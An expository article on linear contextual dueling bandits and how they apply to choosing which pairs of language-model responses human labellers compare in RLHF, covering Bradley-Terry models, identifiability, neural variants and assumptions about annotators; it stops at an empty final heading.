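# Linear contextual dueling bandits and the design of preference-data collection

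## Bandits, duels and human comparisons of model responses

A linear contextual dueling bandit is a mathematical model of learning from comparisons. An algorithm, called the learner, observes a situation, picks two of the available options, and finds out which one a judge prefers. The judge's answers are noisy, but they depend on a hidden score for each option, called the reward. The further one option's reward is above the other's, the more often that option wins. The model is linear because the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights.

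The model grew out of research on web search and recommendation. Since 2023 researchers have also applied it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because developers train these systems partly on human comparisons. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers can generate far more pairs of responses than they can afford to have labeled, and they can use the bandit model to choose which pairs are worth labeling.

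### From slot machines to duels

"One-armed bandit" is old slang for a slot machine. A gambler choosing which of several machines to play next, each with its own unknown payout rate, faces a multi-armed bandit problem. Each option is called an arm. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) dates the study of the problem to a 1933 paper by Thompson.

The problem is hard because a pull reveals only one machine's payout. A gambler who settles early on the machine that looks best (exploitation) may miss a better one that had an unlucky start, while a gambler who keeps trying all of them (exploration) wastes coins on bad machines. Researchers score a strategy by its cumulative regret, the total reward it loses over all rounds compared with always choosing the best arm. If one machine pays a coin 60% of the time and another 40%, every pull of the worse machine adds 0.2 coins to the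 expected regret. A crude compromise is to play the best-looking arm most of the time and a random arm on a small share of rounds.

In a contextual bandit problem, the best arm depends on circumstances, called the context, that the learner can observe before choosing. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) studied this problem on the front page of Yahoo. In each round, the algorithm receives a description of the visitor and the available articles, shows one article, records whether the visitor clicks, and updates its estimates. It doesn't learn how the visitor would have reacted to the other articles. On a log of more than 33 million events, the method collected 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit algorithm that ignored the visitor, and the advantage grew when data were scarce. It did better because it generalizes, using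 one visitor's click to improve its estimates for similar visitors and articles. Language models need to generalize even more, since most prompts appear only once.

Both kinds of bandit assume that the learner receives a numerical reward. *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue, Broder and colleagues, 2009) drops that assumption. The learner picks two of K arms, and a noisy comparison, called a duel, determines the winner. The standard example is a search engine newly installed on a company's internal network, with K built-in ranking methods. Nobody knows which method best suits the company's documents, so the engine mixes the results of two methods into one list and records which method's results get more clicks.

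Here the learner never observes how much reward it has given up, so Yue and colleagues had to define regret in terms of the duels. For each arm in a duel, they take the probability that the best arm would have beaten it and subtract one half, then add the two results. If the best arm would beat the two chosen arms with probabilities 0.7 and 0.6, that round adds 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 to the regret. A learner that has found the best arm can avoid further regret by duelling that arm against itself, but it learns nothing more from such duels, which matters when their purpose is to gather data.

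### Why ask for a comparison rather than a score

Some qualities have no natural unit. Yue and colleagues mention the taste of food and the attractiveness of a product, which people struggle to score but can compare fairly easily. Pairwise questions also remove the noise caused by differences in strictness. Two labellers who grade responses from one to ten may disagree because one is stricter, but they can still agree on which of two responses is better.

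Most of the hard evidence comes from web search. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) describes search users' feedback as considerably more reliable when interpreted as a relative comparison than as an absolute label. *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability* (Saha and Krishnamurthy, 2021) cites a 2013 experiment in which Hofmann's group mixed the results of two ranking algorithms and counted clicks as votes. The votes accurately reflected users' preferences and cost much less than experts' relevance ratings.

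That evidence only partly applies to chatbots. Users click in the course of what they were already doing, whereas a labeller has to read two long answers and may need to check facts in both. The better argument for comparisons in this setting is that experts often find it hard to produce the best action themselves and much easier to choose between two, as Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues note in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning with Preference-Based Active Queries* (2023). For example, writing an ideal answer to a medical question takes far more skill and time than picking the better of two drafts.

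Each duel yields a single yes-or-no label, which records which response won but not whether the two responses were poor or excellent. A learner therefore needs many duels, or well-chosen ones.

### How comparisons train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such labels to improve a language model. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual four-step procedure.

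1. The developer gives the language model a prompt and samples several responses, often at different "temperatures", a setting that controls how random the output is.
2. A human labeller reads two of the responses to that prompt and marks the preferred one. The developer repeats this over many prompts.
3. The developer fits a reward model, a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. Fitting means finding the reward function under which the labellers' recorded choices are most probable, so that preferred responses tend to receive higher numbers than rejected ones.
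4. The developer tunes the language model to write responses that the reward model rates highly, typically with a reinforcement learning algorithm named proximal policy optimization.

The fourth step includes a brake. Write φ₀ for the language model at the start, φ for the model under tuning and r̂ for the fitted reward. Tuning maximizes

E[r̂(x, y)] − γ · KL(φ ‖ φ₀),

where x is a prompt, y is a response that φ writes to it, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL measures how far the response probabilities of φ have moved away from those of φ₀. The constant γ sets the price of moving. Without this term the tuned model could wander off into strange text that the reward model happens to overrate, since the reward model has only seen responses of the kind that φ₀ writes.

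Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the labelled pairs, without a separate reward model. The language model itself serves as the reward model, and a response's reward is high if the tuned model gives it much more probability than the starting model did. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one.

DPO removes a training stage but does not reduce the number of labels needed. Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, stress that both approaches need a large amount of preference data, and cite Zephyr-7b-beta, an open chat model whose preference dataset held about 62,000 items. Sekhari and colleagues report that InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, used around 30,000 pieces of human feedback, a tiny amount compared with the internet-scale text used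 to train the underlying model. Both systems are several years old, but they show the scale of labeling that the theory was meant to reduce.

### Where the choice of duels arises

After sampling responses, a developer has to decide which pairs to send to labellers. Suppose the developer has N prompts, samples K responses to each, and can pay for T labelled pairs. Each prompt yields K(K − 1)/2 different pairs, so there are N · K(K − 1)/2 candidates in total. According to Scheid and colleagues, N and T are usually between 1,000 and 100,000, and K goes up to a few dozen. With 10,000 prompts and 12 responses to each, there are 66 pairs per prompt and 660,000 altogether, so a budget of 10,000 labels covers about 1.5% of them.

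According to Scheid and colleagues, the common practice is to draw two of the K responses at random. This is easy and needs no theory, but a label on two nearly identical responses costs as much as a label on a comparison whose result the reward model cannot predict. They complain that the literature has focused on the third and fourth steps of RLHF and paid very little attention to choosing which responses to compare, although all the later steps depend on that choice.

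The dueling bandit describes the choice directly. The table sets the language-model case beside the web-search case from which the vocabulary comes.

| Bandit term | In web search | In language-model training |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The user and the query | A prompt |
| Arm | A candidate ranking of documents | A candidate response to the prompt |
| Duel | Two rankings mixed into one list, with clicks deciding | A labelled pair: two responses to one prompt, with a labeller deciding |

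The learner here is the procedure that picks pairs and estimates the reward. It need not be the language model, which at this stage only supplies the arms.

The correspondence is close, but the settings differ in ways that change which choices are good. A search engine serves real users while it learns, so every bad ranking it shows does some harm. Scheid and colleagues remark that nobody is hurt when a paid labeller compares two bad responses. They therefore replace cumulative regret with simple regret, which counts only the reward lost by the final recommendation after all the labels are in. Under that measure, a duel between two poor responses can be an excellent choice. Ji and colleagues keep cumulative regret but count the loss on only one of the two responses, reasoning that a user offered several would take the best. They also separately count the labels the learner requests.

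The other difference is timing. A search engine receives the clicks on one results page before it composes the next. Labelling projects send out work in bulk, and Scheid and colleagues consider it impractical to wait for each answer before choosing the next pair. A developer can choose all the pairs in advance, or work in batches and use the answers from earlier batches to choose later pairs.

### How the framework reached language models

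The dueling bandit of 2009 could not have handled this problem. Yue and colleagues assumed a fixed set of K arms with a consistent ranking from best to worst, and their algorithms' regret grew in proportion to K. That growth is tolerable for a dozen ranking methods, but it makes the approach useless for a language model, where the arms are pieces of text that change with every prompt.

Dudík and colleagues added context in 2015. Their learner looks for a good policy, a rule that maps each context to an arm. They also dropped the assumption of a consistent ranking, because a population of users can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even if each individual is consistent. In such a cycle no single policy beats all the others, so they aimed for a random mixture of policies that wins at least half of its duels against any opponent. Choosing rock, paper or scissors with equal probability is one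 such mixture. A mixture like this always exists, but finding it takes a lot of computation. The first of their algorithms needs time and memory proportional to the number of policies, and the faster ones rely on a ready-made solver for classification problems.

Linear rewards make large sets of arms manageable because the number of weights to estimate does not depend on the number of arms. *Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Contextual Preference Bandits* (Saha, 2021) describes each arm by d numerical features and assumes that its score is a weighted sum of them. The learner then has d weights to estimate, and the best achievable cumulative regret over T rounds grows like √(dT), up to logarithmic factors. *Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models* (Bengs, Saha and Hüllermeier, 2022) keeps the linear score but allows a wider family of rules for converting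 a difference in score into a probability of winning. Both papers assume that every arm has a single hidden score, so some arm is always best and preferences cannot form cycles, although the preferences of the people giving the answers may do so. Dudík and colleagues had not made this assumption.

Ji and colleagues name three theoretical works from 2023, led by Zhu, Xiong and Sekhari, that treat RLHF as a dueling bandit. They single out Sekhari's for also addressing how many labels the learner needs. Its algorithm can skip requesting a comparison when it has already identified the best arm. Bandit methods have since been used with language models in many other ways, such as selecting prompts and deciding when to call an external tool. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) covers more than 100 papers on the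 combination and lists alignment with human preferences as one of ten components of a language-model system.

Two 2024 papers apply linear dueling bandits to preference-data collection in different ways. Ji and colleagues let the learner decide during labelling whether to query the next pair, while Scheid and colleagues choose all T pairs before labelling begins. Both assume that the learner is given a vector of d features for every prompt-response combination and that the reward is linear in those features.

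## A linear reward in an embedding space

A learner that chooses between pairs of responses needs a formula for the probability that one response beats another. In the linear contextual dueling bandit, this formula has four parts: an embedding, a reward, a difference between two embeddings, and a function that turns reward gaps into probabilities.

### The model line by line

The embedding ψ(x, y) is a list of d numbers that represents prompt x together with response y. The learner can compute it for any prompt and response before anyone labels them. In practice, a neural network produces the numbers. Scheid and colleagues mention sentence encoders such as BERT and SBERT, which convert text into a vector. More usually, they write, the developer removes the last layer of a trained model, so that it outputs the internal activations that layer would have received. There are often hundreds or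 thousands of these activations.

The embedding has to represent the prompt and the response jointly. If a developer embedded them separately and concatenated the two vectors, the vectors for two responses to the same prompt would differ only in the response part. The difference in linear reward between "Paris" and "Rome" would then be the same whether the prompt asked for the capital of France or Italy.

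The reward is a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates:

r(x, y) = ⟨θ*, ψ(x, y)⟩ = θ*₁ψ₁(x, y) + … + θ*_d ψ_d(x, y).

The reward parameter θ* holds the d unknown weights, which are the same for every prompt.

In a duel between responses y and y′, only the reward gap matters. Because the reward is linear, the gap depends on a single vector:

r(x, y) − r(x, y′) = ⟨θ*, b⟩, where b = ψ(x, y) − ψ(x, y′).

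This b is the difference vector of the duel. Two duels with the same b have the same predicted outcome, even if their prompts are unrelated.

The last part is the link function, here the logistic function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), which gives the Bradley-Terry model of preferences:

P(y beats y′) = σ(⟨θ*, b⟩).

A gap of zero gives a probability of 50%, and large gaps give probabilities near 0% or 100%. Swapping the two responses flips the sign of b, and since σ(−u) = 1 − σ(u), the two probabilities add up to one. People's actual answers may not follow this curve.

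As an example, let d = 2 and θ* = (2, 1), and suppose the first coordinate measures accuracy and the second friendliness, so accuracy counts twice as much as friendliness. The coordinates of real embeddings rarely have such clear meanings. Prompt 1 has three responses: A with embedding (0.9, 0.1), B with (0.6, 0.6) and C with (0.1, 0.2). Their rewards are 2 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.9 for A, 1.8 for B and 0.4 for C. Prompt 2 has two responses, D and E, whose difference vector is (0.2, 0.1).

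| Duel | Difference vector b | Reward gap | Chance that the first response wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | (0.3, −0.5) | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| A against C | (0.8, −0.1) | 1.5 | 81.8% |
| B against C | (0.5, 0.4) | 1.4 | 80.2% |
| D against E | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.5 | 62.2% |

A is more accurate than B but much less friendly, and the two differences nearly cancel. The example doesn't give separate embeddings for D and E because the model uses only the difference between them. The embeddings could be (0.5, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.4), or (0.9, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.1), and D would beat E equally often in both cases.

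### What duels cannot reveal

A feature that depends only on the prompt has the same value for both responses, so it disappears from b. If the example had a third coordinate that equals 1 for every response to Prompt 1 and 0 for every response to Prompt 2, with a weight of 50, the rewards of A, B and C would rise to 51.9, 51.8 and 50.4. A would still beat B 52.5% of the time, and no number of duels could recover that weight. More generally, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) states that adding the same constant to every score leaves all preference probabilities unchanged. When both responses in every duel answer the same prompt, the constant can also differ from prompt to prompt.

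This doesn't matter when choosing the best response to a given prompt, or in the tuning step of RLHF, where a constant attached to the prompt adds the same amount to the objective whatever the language model writes. But rewards for different prompts are not comparable, so a developer can't use them to find the prompts on which a chatbot performs worst.

Comparing responses to different prompts would remove this limit. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that the mathematics doesn't require both responses to answer the same prompt. They also argue that cross-prompt pairs have larger reward gaps on average, so labellers would judge more of them correctly. Their proof assumes that the rewards of responses to any one prompt follow a symmetric distribution with a single peak, and that labellers can make cross-prompt comparisons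 at all. It is not obvious what it means for a good recipe to be better than a mediocre proof. The contextual dueling bandit avoids this issue by keeping both arms in the same context.

Duels also cannot separate the length of θ* from the noise in the answers. Suppose the probability of winning is σ(⟨θ*, b⟩/s), where s measures how noisy the judges are. Then θ* = (2, 1) with s = 1 and θ* = (4, 2) with s = 2 give the same probability for every duel. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (Li and Xu, 2026) follows the standard practice of fixing s and estimating only the weights, with s = 1 in most of its examples. The length of θ* then measures how decisive the answers are. If a developer switches to careless labellers who double the noise, the fitted weights shrink by half. The ranking of responses stays the same, but halving the rewards affects tuning in the same way as doubling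 γ, the penalty on moving away from the starting model.

For the same reason, a limit on the length of θ* is an assumption about how labellers answer. Scheid and colleagues assume that every embedding and θ* itself have length at most 1, so the reward gap never exceeds 2 and no response can beat another more than about 88% of the time. If labellers prefer a correct answer to gibberish 95% of the time, the gap is about 2.9 and the assumption fails. It also fails in the running example, where θ* has length 2.24. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Li, Zhao and Gu, 2024) allows any finite bound B on the length of θ*, so the example meets this condition.

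If the duels are poorly chosen, even a large number of labels may not determine the weights. Suppose a developer collects thousands of labels, all on D against E. The win rate of 62.2% corresponds to a gap of 0.5, so the developer learns that 0.2θ₁ + 0.1θ₂ = 0.5. The true θ* = (2, 1) satisfies this equation, but so do (2.5, 0) and (0, 5). With (2.5, 0), A is the best response to Prompt 1, while with (0, 5), B beats A 92% of the time. More labels on D against E would never distinguish these possibilities, but adding a single new kind of duel could. According to Li and Xu, when the weights are otherwise unrestricted, the win probabilities determine them if and only if the difference vectors of the chosen duels span all d dimensions. Equivalently, the design matrix, which is the sum of b bᵀ over those duels, must be positive definite.

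### How one prompt's answers inform another

Suppose instead that a developer has labels only for Prompt 1, and so many of them that the win rates are known almost exactly. A beats B 52.5% of the time, which means a gap of 0.1, and A beats C 81.8% of the time, which means a gap of 1.5. This gives two equations in two unknowns:

0.3θ₁ − 0.5θ₂ = 0.1
0.8θ₁ − 0.1θ₂ = 1.5

The solution is θ = (2, 1). The developer can now predict that D beats E 62.2% of the time, although nobody has labelled a response to Prompt 2. With a realistic number of labels, the estimates would be rough, but each label on Prompt 1 would still make the prediction for Prompt 2 more precise.

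Li and Xu give an example in which learning the weights w₁ and w₂ requires comparisons within two separate groups of items. Items 1 and 2 have features (0, 0) and (1, 1), and items 3 and 4 have (0, 1) and (1, 0). Judges compare item 1 with item 2 and item 3 with item 4, but never items from different pairs. The first comparison reveals w₁ + w₂ and the second reveals w₁ − w₂. Together they determine both weights, and therefore the scores of all four items. Preference data for language models has the same structure, because each prompt forms a separate group and no duel compares responses to different prompts.

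A single θ* for all prompts still allows people to want different things from a medical answer and a poem, because the embedding can contain separate coordinates for accuracy in medical answers and accuracy in poems, each with its own weight. Separate coordinates increase d and reduce sharing across prompts, so a label on a poem provides little information about how much accuracy matters in medicine.

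### One weight per feature, or one score per item

The original Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, has no features and gives each item its own free score. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) writes it in the notation used here. The difference vector has a 1 in the position of the first item, a −1 in the position of the second and zeros elsewhere, and the scores must sum to zero so that no constant can be added to all of them. The classical model is therefore a linear model with one coordinate per item, and it cannot use features to generalize from one item to another.

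This works well when there are few items and many comparisons. Sun and colleagues cite Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers from language models. It had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, and each model appeared in over 26,000 of them on average. They also cite theoretical results showing that estimating N free scores from random comparisons takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons, while the best known methods need on the order of N log³ N.

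Preference datasets fall far short of that. According to Sun and colleagues, a typical one holds N/2 comparisons for N prompt-response combinations, since each response takes part in only one duel. For the developer with 10,000 prompts, 12 responses to each and a budget of 10,000 labels, the classical model would have 120,000 scores to estimate, and most responses would never appear in a duel. It would also have no scores for new responses, which the tuning step needs.

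Bradley-Terry regression replaces the free scores with a function of known features. Sun and colleagues trace the linear version to Springall in 1973. Fitting the linear version is ordinary logistic regression, the standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, with the difference vector b as input and the judge's choice as output. It has only d unknowns, and the fitted weights can be used to compute a reward for any new response. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, conclude that Bradley-Terry regression is the better theoretical description of modern reward models, because these models work on the embeddings of a pre-trained language model.

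Li and Xu also describe a hybrid in which each item's score is a linear function of its features plus a free residual for whatever the features miss. This suits a setting where many customers compare a few hundred products. For language-model responses, it brings back one unknown per response, and a new response's residual can't be estimated until someone compares that response with another.

### Is the reward really linear?

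The best argument for assuming a linear reward is that neural reward models usually end in a linear layer. The earlier layers turn the text into a list of activations, and the last layer multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. If ψ is that list of activations, the reward model is linear in ψ by construction. As long as the earlier layers stay fixed, the linear bandit requires no assumptions beyond those the developer already makes by using the reward model.

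The model has to be linear only in the weights, so the features can be any function of the text. Li and Xu show how to approximate a curve by splitting the range of an attribute at fixed breakpoints and giving each segment its own weight. This lets the reward rise with response length up to 200 words, for example, and fall after that.

But training on preference labels usually changes the earlier layers along with the last one, so the final embedding differs from the one the developer used to choose the duels. The reward is linear in the embedding of the finished reward model, which doesn't exist until the labels have been collected. For example, an encoder trained on general text may give nearly identical embeddings to a right and a wrong answer to a sum that differ in one digit, so that b is close to zero and the duel looks worthless. A network trained to reward correct arithmetic would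 give them clearly different embeddings. Scheid and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty when they decline to measure success by distance in the embedding space, because distance is a poor guide to the difference in quality between two responses.

Even with a fixed embedding, the true reward may not be linear in it. Suppose one coordinate measures formality, and users like a moderate amount. Three responses that are otherwise alike have formality 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Any linear reward either scores the middle response between the other two or ties all three, so it can never rank the middle one first. More labels would reduce the learner's estimated uncertainty without correcting this error.

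Some departures from linearity matter less. Sun and colleagues observe that picking good responses requires only the right order, so a reward model can distort the scores as long as it preserves their order. If the true reward were the cube of a linear function, a linear reward could still rank every pair correctly while giving the wrong probabilities. This does not help with formality, where a linear reward gets the order itself wrong.

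### Replacing the linear formula with a neural network

The most direct approach is to learn the shape of the reward as well. *Neural Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) keeps the logistic link but computes the reward with a neural network h, which takes the features of a prompt-response pair as input. The algorithm runs in rounds.

1. It trains the network on all the duels so far, making the recorded answers as probable as possible.
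2. It picks the response with the highest predicted reward as the first arm.
3. It picks the second arm by adding a bonus to each predicted reward. The bonus is large when past duels leave much doubt about the gap between that response and the first arm.
4. It requests a label for the pair.

A variant replaces the bonus with a random value drawn around each candidate's predicted advantage over the first arm, and picks the candidate with the highest value.

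The guarantee for this method relies on a return to linearity. A very wide network hardly moves from its initial weights θ₀ during training, and over such small distances its output is almost linear in the weights:

h(z; θ) ≈ ⟨g(z; θ₀), θ − θ₀⟩.

Here z is the list of input features, and g(z; θ₀) lists how fast the network's output changes with each weight at the start of training. This g acts as a new embedding with one coordinate per network weight, and the linear bandit analysis applies to it. Verma and colleagues use it to bound the error in the predicted reward gap between any two arms. They can't bound the error in the rewards themselves because duels reveal only differences in reward.

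From this, Verma and colleagues derive a bound on cumulative regret whose main term grows like d̃√T/κ, up to logarithmic factors. The constant κ is the smallest slope of the link function over the possible reward gaps. The effective dimension d̃ replaces d and roughly measures the number of independent directions in which the new embeddings differ. The average regret per round shrinks to zero only if d̃ grows more slowly than √T, which they assume.

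The required network width is a more serious limitation. In the paper's bound, the error of the linear approximation after T duels is proportional to m^(−1/6) · T^(4/3), where m is the width, ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof requires this error to fall to the order of 1/T, so m has to grow like T¹⁴. For 1,000 duels that is a width of about 10⁴², before constants, whereas the networks in the experiments have a width of 50. The theorem is therefore better read as a reason to expect the method to work than as a guarantee for any network that someone could build.

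The proof uses g computed once, at the initial weights. In the experiments, Verma and colleagues recompute g every round at the current weights, for all past pairs. This is a sensible way to handle an embedding that changes during training, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

They tested the method on artificial problems with five features and five arms. The true rewards were 10⟨z, θ⟩² and cos(3⟨z, θ⟩), and the linear competitors included the algorithm by Bengs, Saha and Hüllermeier. The neural methods had much lower regret, while the regret of the linear methods kept growing at a steady rate. This confirms that a linear learner fails when the true reward is far from linear. It doesn't show how far from linear human preferences are in a language model's embedding, because the test functions were curves that no linear reward could fit.

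### Neural-ADB and general reward classes

In *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Verma, Lin and colleagues (2025) adapt the neural method to data collection, where only the final recommendation counts. Their algorithm, Neural-ADB, also chooses the prompt. It selects the prompt with the pair of responses whose reward gap is most uncertain, then picks two responses to that prompt using the rule from *Neural Dueling Bandits*. After T labels, it recommends the response with the highest predicted reward for each prompt. The paper measures success by the reward lost on the worst prompt, which is the simple regret that Scheid and colleagues use.

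The stated guarantee is that this loss shrinks like √(d̃/T), up to logarithmic factors. If d̃ stays fixed, four times as many labels would halve the loss. The proof assumes that the chosen duels keep adding information in every direction of the new embedding, which has one coordinate per network weight. T duels can cover at most T directions, so this requires more labels than weights. But the proof also inherits the requirement of an extremely wide network, which has far more weights than labels. The two conditions are hard to satisfy together, which is a reason to be cautious about the rate.

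The experimental results are more encouraging, though the test problems are again artificial. With 20 features, 10 arms and three nonlinear reward functions, the version of Neural-ADB with an uncertainty bonus had a lower average loss than every competitor, including random selection and neural versions of earlier methods. Its loss on the worst prompt was also the lowest for two of the three functions. The paper leaves the alignment of language models to future work.

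Dropping linearity also requires more labels. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural reward model trained on a fixed embedding converges to the true reward, up to an additive constant, if the true reward is smooth enough and training comes close to the best possible fit. The leading factor in their error bound shrinks like n^(−s/(s + d)), where n is the number of comparisons, s measures the smoothness and regularity of the problem, and d is the embedding dimension. If s = 2, halving this factor takes four times as many comparisons when d = 2 and 2,048 times as many when d = 20, and real embeddings have far more dimensions than that. The bound describes the worst case among smooth rewards, and actual preferences may be much simpler, but it explains why theorists are reluctant to give up the linear assumption.

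Another option is to assume no particular formula for the reward. Li and colleagues first analyse a linear reward, for which their algorithm's regret grows as d√T, nearly the best possible. They then extend the analysis to general reward functions and recover regret bounds in several cases, including finite sets of arms and finite sets of models. With a finite set of models, the learner starts from a list of candidate reward functions, which can take any form, but whoever writes the list must include the true function.

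## What the model assumes about human answers

The formula σ(⟨θ*, b⟩) makes assumptions about the labellers as well as the responses. It assumes that every choice is based on a single reward, that only the reward gap affects the odds, that answers are independent, that the reward doesn't change over time, that all annotators share one θ*, that there are no ties, and that presentation order has no effect. Any of these assumptions can fail even when the embedding supports a linear reward.

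### One reward behind every choice

If each response has a single reward, preferences cannot form a cycle. Statisticians call this property stochastic transitivity, and it comes in several strengths. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) gives the standard definitions. They apply to any three responses i, j and k for which p_ij and p_jk are both at least 1/2, where p_ij is the probability that response i beats response j.

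- Weak stochastic transitivity requires p_ik to be at least 1/2.
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires p_ik to be at least as large as both p_ij and p_jk.

The Bradley-Terry model implies both conditions. If i beats j at least half the time, and j beats k at least half the time, then i's reward is at least as high as j's, and j's is at least as high as k's. The reward gap between i and k is the sum of the other two gaps, so it is at least as large as either. Since the link function is increasing, p_ik is at least as large as both p_ij and p_jk, which is the strong condition. Both of those are at least 1/2, so p_ik is too, which is the weak condition. This argument uses only the fact that the logistic function is increasing and equals 1/2 at zero, so no link function with these properties can produce win probabilities that violate the strong condition.

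A group of annotators can easily violate the strong condition while satisfying the weak one. Suppose 100 annotators compare responses F, G and H. Fifty-one like F best, the other 49 like F least, and 90 prefer G to H. Then F beats both G and H 51% of the time, and G beats H 90% of the time. Strong transitivity requires F to beat H at least 90% of the time.

One person can violate even the weak condition. Three drafts might have accuracy 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and friendliness 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A labeller who doesn't notice accuracy differences as small as 0.1 picks the friendlier of two neighbouring drafts, so the second beats the first and the third beats the second. But the labeller does notice the accuracy difference of 0.2 between the first and the third, so the first beats the third.

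Okahara and colleagues trace reports of such cycles in human judgment to Tversky's 1969 work, as does Toyoda (2026) in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*. Toyoda points out that the usual tests don't help anyone who wants to rely on transitivity, because they start from the hypothesis that it holds, so a dataset too small to reveal violations passes. Toyoda's test starts from the hypothesis that weak transitivity fails and looks for evidence against it. For three responses with observed win rates of 60% in a consistent order, his formula requires a little over 100 comparisons of each pair to reach the conventional 5% significance level.

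In preference datasets for language models, each response typically appears in only one duel, so the data contain no three responses that labellers have compared with one another. Such a dataset cannot show whether labellers' preferences are transitive.

Some human evidence comes from the Moral Machine, an experiment in which people decide whom a runaway car should hit. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) fitted a mixture of Bradley-Terry models to existing crowdsourced answers. The fit spread those answers over the equivalent of 2.57 rankings (95% interval 2.48 to 2.67). This may simply mean that different people rank the victims differently.

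### Cycles in language models' own choices

Chawla and colleagues mainly study the preferences of language models rather than those of people. They asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair of 50 items on each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, whom a car should hit, which US city has more inhabitants, and which isotope has the longer half-life. They presented every pair in both orders, with four wordings and random item labels. They then measured the average shortfall from strong transitivity and compared it with the shortfall that noise around a single ranking would produce.

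In every combination of model and task, the shortfall was too large for noise to explain (p < 0.01), even with the wording and order held fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues propose that each model has several consistent rankings and uses one for each answer. Their mixture often predicted held-out answers better than a single ranking, but it doesn't explain all the violations. For Gemma 4 31B, the fitted mixture had only one ranking on three of the four tasks, although the test had detected violations on those tasks too. The mixture for OLMo 3 7B had the equivalent of 4.86 rankings for city populations. That question has right answers, so the extra rankings probably reflect confusion more than competing values. In simulations,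 the fitting method was also less accurate with five rankings. These results matter when language models supply the labels, but they don't measure how consistent human labellers are.

### Only the reward gap matters

Bengs and colleagues derive the link function by assuming that the judge perceives each response's reward with a random error and picks the response that seems better. The distribution of the errors determines the link. Gumbel errors, which follow a skewed bell curve, give the logistic function and so the Bradley-Terry model. Gaussian errors give the Thurstone-Mosteller model, and exponential errors give a link based on the Laplace distribution. The learner has to know the error distribution in advance.

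The table compares the three links after scaling them to have the same slope at a gap of zero.

| Reward gap | Logistic | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 52.5% | 52.4% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 73.5% | 69.7% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 97.0% | 88.8% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.9% | 95.9% |

The choice of link hardly matters for close comparisons, but at a gap of 5 the worse response wins 0.7% of the time under the logistic link, 0.1% under the Gaussian and 4.1% under the Laplace. A labeller who is inattentive in 10% of duels and answers those at random will pick the worse response at least 5% of the time, however bad it is. Under the logistic model, each such answer on an easy pair is strong evidence that the gap is small, so a few careless labels can shrink all the fitted weights.

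Adding a term for random answers addresses this. Chawla and colleagues use the formula α/2 + (1 − α)σ(gap), where α is the share of answers given at random, and estimate α together with the scores.

A more serious objection is that some pairs are harder to judge than others with the same gap. A labeller can easily compare two versions of a proof that differ in one wrong line once they find the line, but may be undecided between two essays that take different approaches. No link function can represent this difference, because its only input is the gap. If difficulty varied only from prompt to prompt, the developer could account for it by rescaling each prompt's embeddings, but the model cannot represent difficulty that varies between pairs on the same prompt.

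The fitted rewards may not keep the right order, so the usual reply that choosing a good response requires only the right order may not help. In the example of F, G and H, a majority puts F first, but a Bradley-Terry fit with a free score for each response puts G first. With equal numbers of labels on each pair, the best fit makes each response's predicted total of wins equal its observed total. G wins 49% of its duels against F and 90% against H, while F wins 51% against each of the others, so G gets the higher score.

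### Independent answers and a stable reward

The standard analysis assumes that labels are independent, but labelling projects collect many answers from each person, and those answers reflect that person's habits. Suppose 50 labellers give 200 answers each, and any two answers from the same labeller have a correlation of 0.05. An average win rate computed from these 10,000 labels is then as uncertain as one computed from about 900 independent labels. The estimate may still be right on average, but confidence intervals that assume independence will be far too narrow. A developer can reduce the problem by employing more labellers for fewer answers each, or by recording who gave each answer and allowing for the correlation in the analysis.

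The reward can also drift, for instance when a developer revises the labelling guidelines or labellers tire of a style. If the duels arrive in random order, the fitted weights describe an average over the whole project. Drift is a worse problem for a learner that chooses duels in sequence, because it may select duels that mostly test accuracy before the change and mostly test friendliness after it. The accuracy and friendliness weights then describe different periods.

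*Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm for the extreme case in which θ* may change every round, using a linear link and a fixed set of arms. The guarantee compares the learner with the single arm that does best over all rounds, so it holds under drift but doesn't ensure that the learner tracks the best arm as it changes. Language-model training rarely has a fixed set of arms, because each prompt has its own responses.

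### One θ* for all annotators

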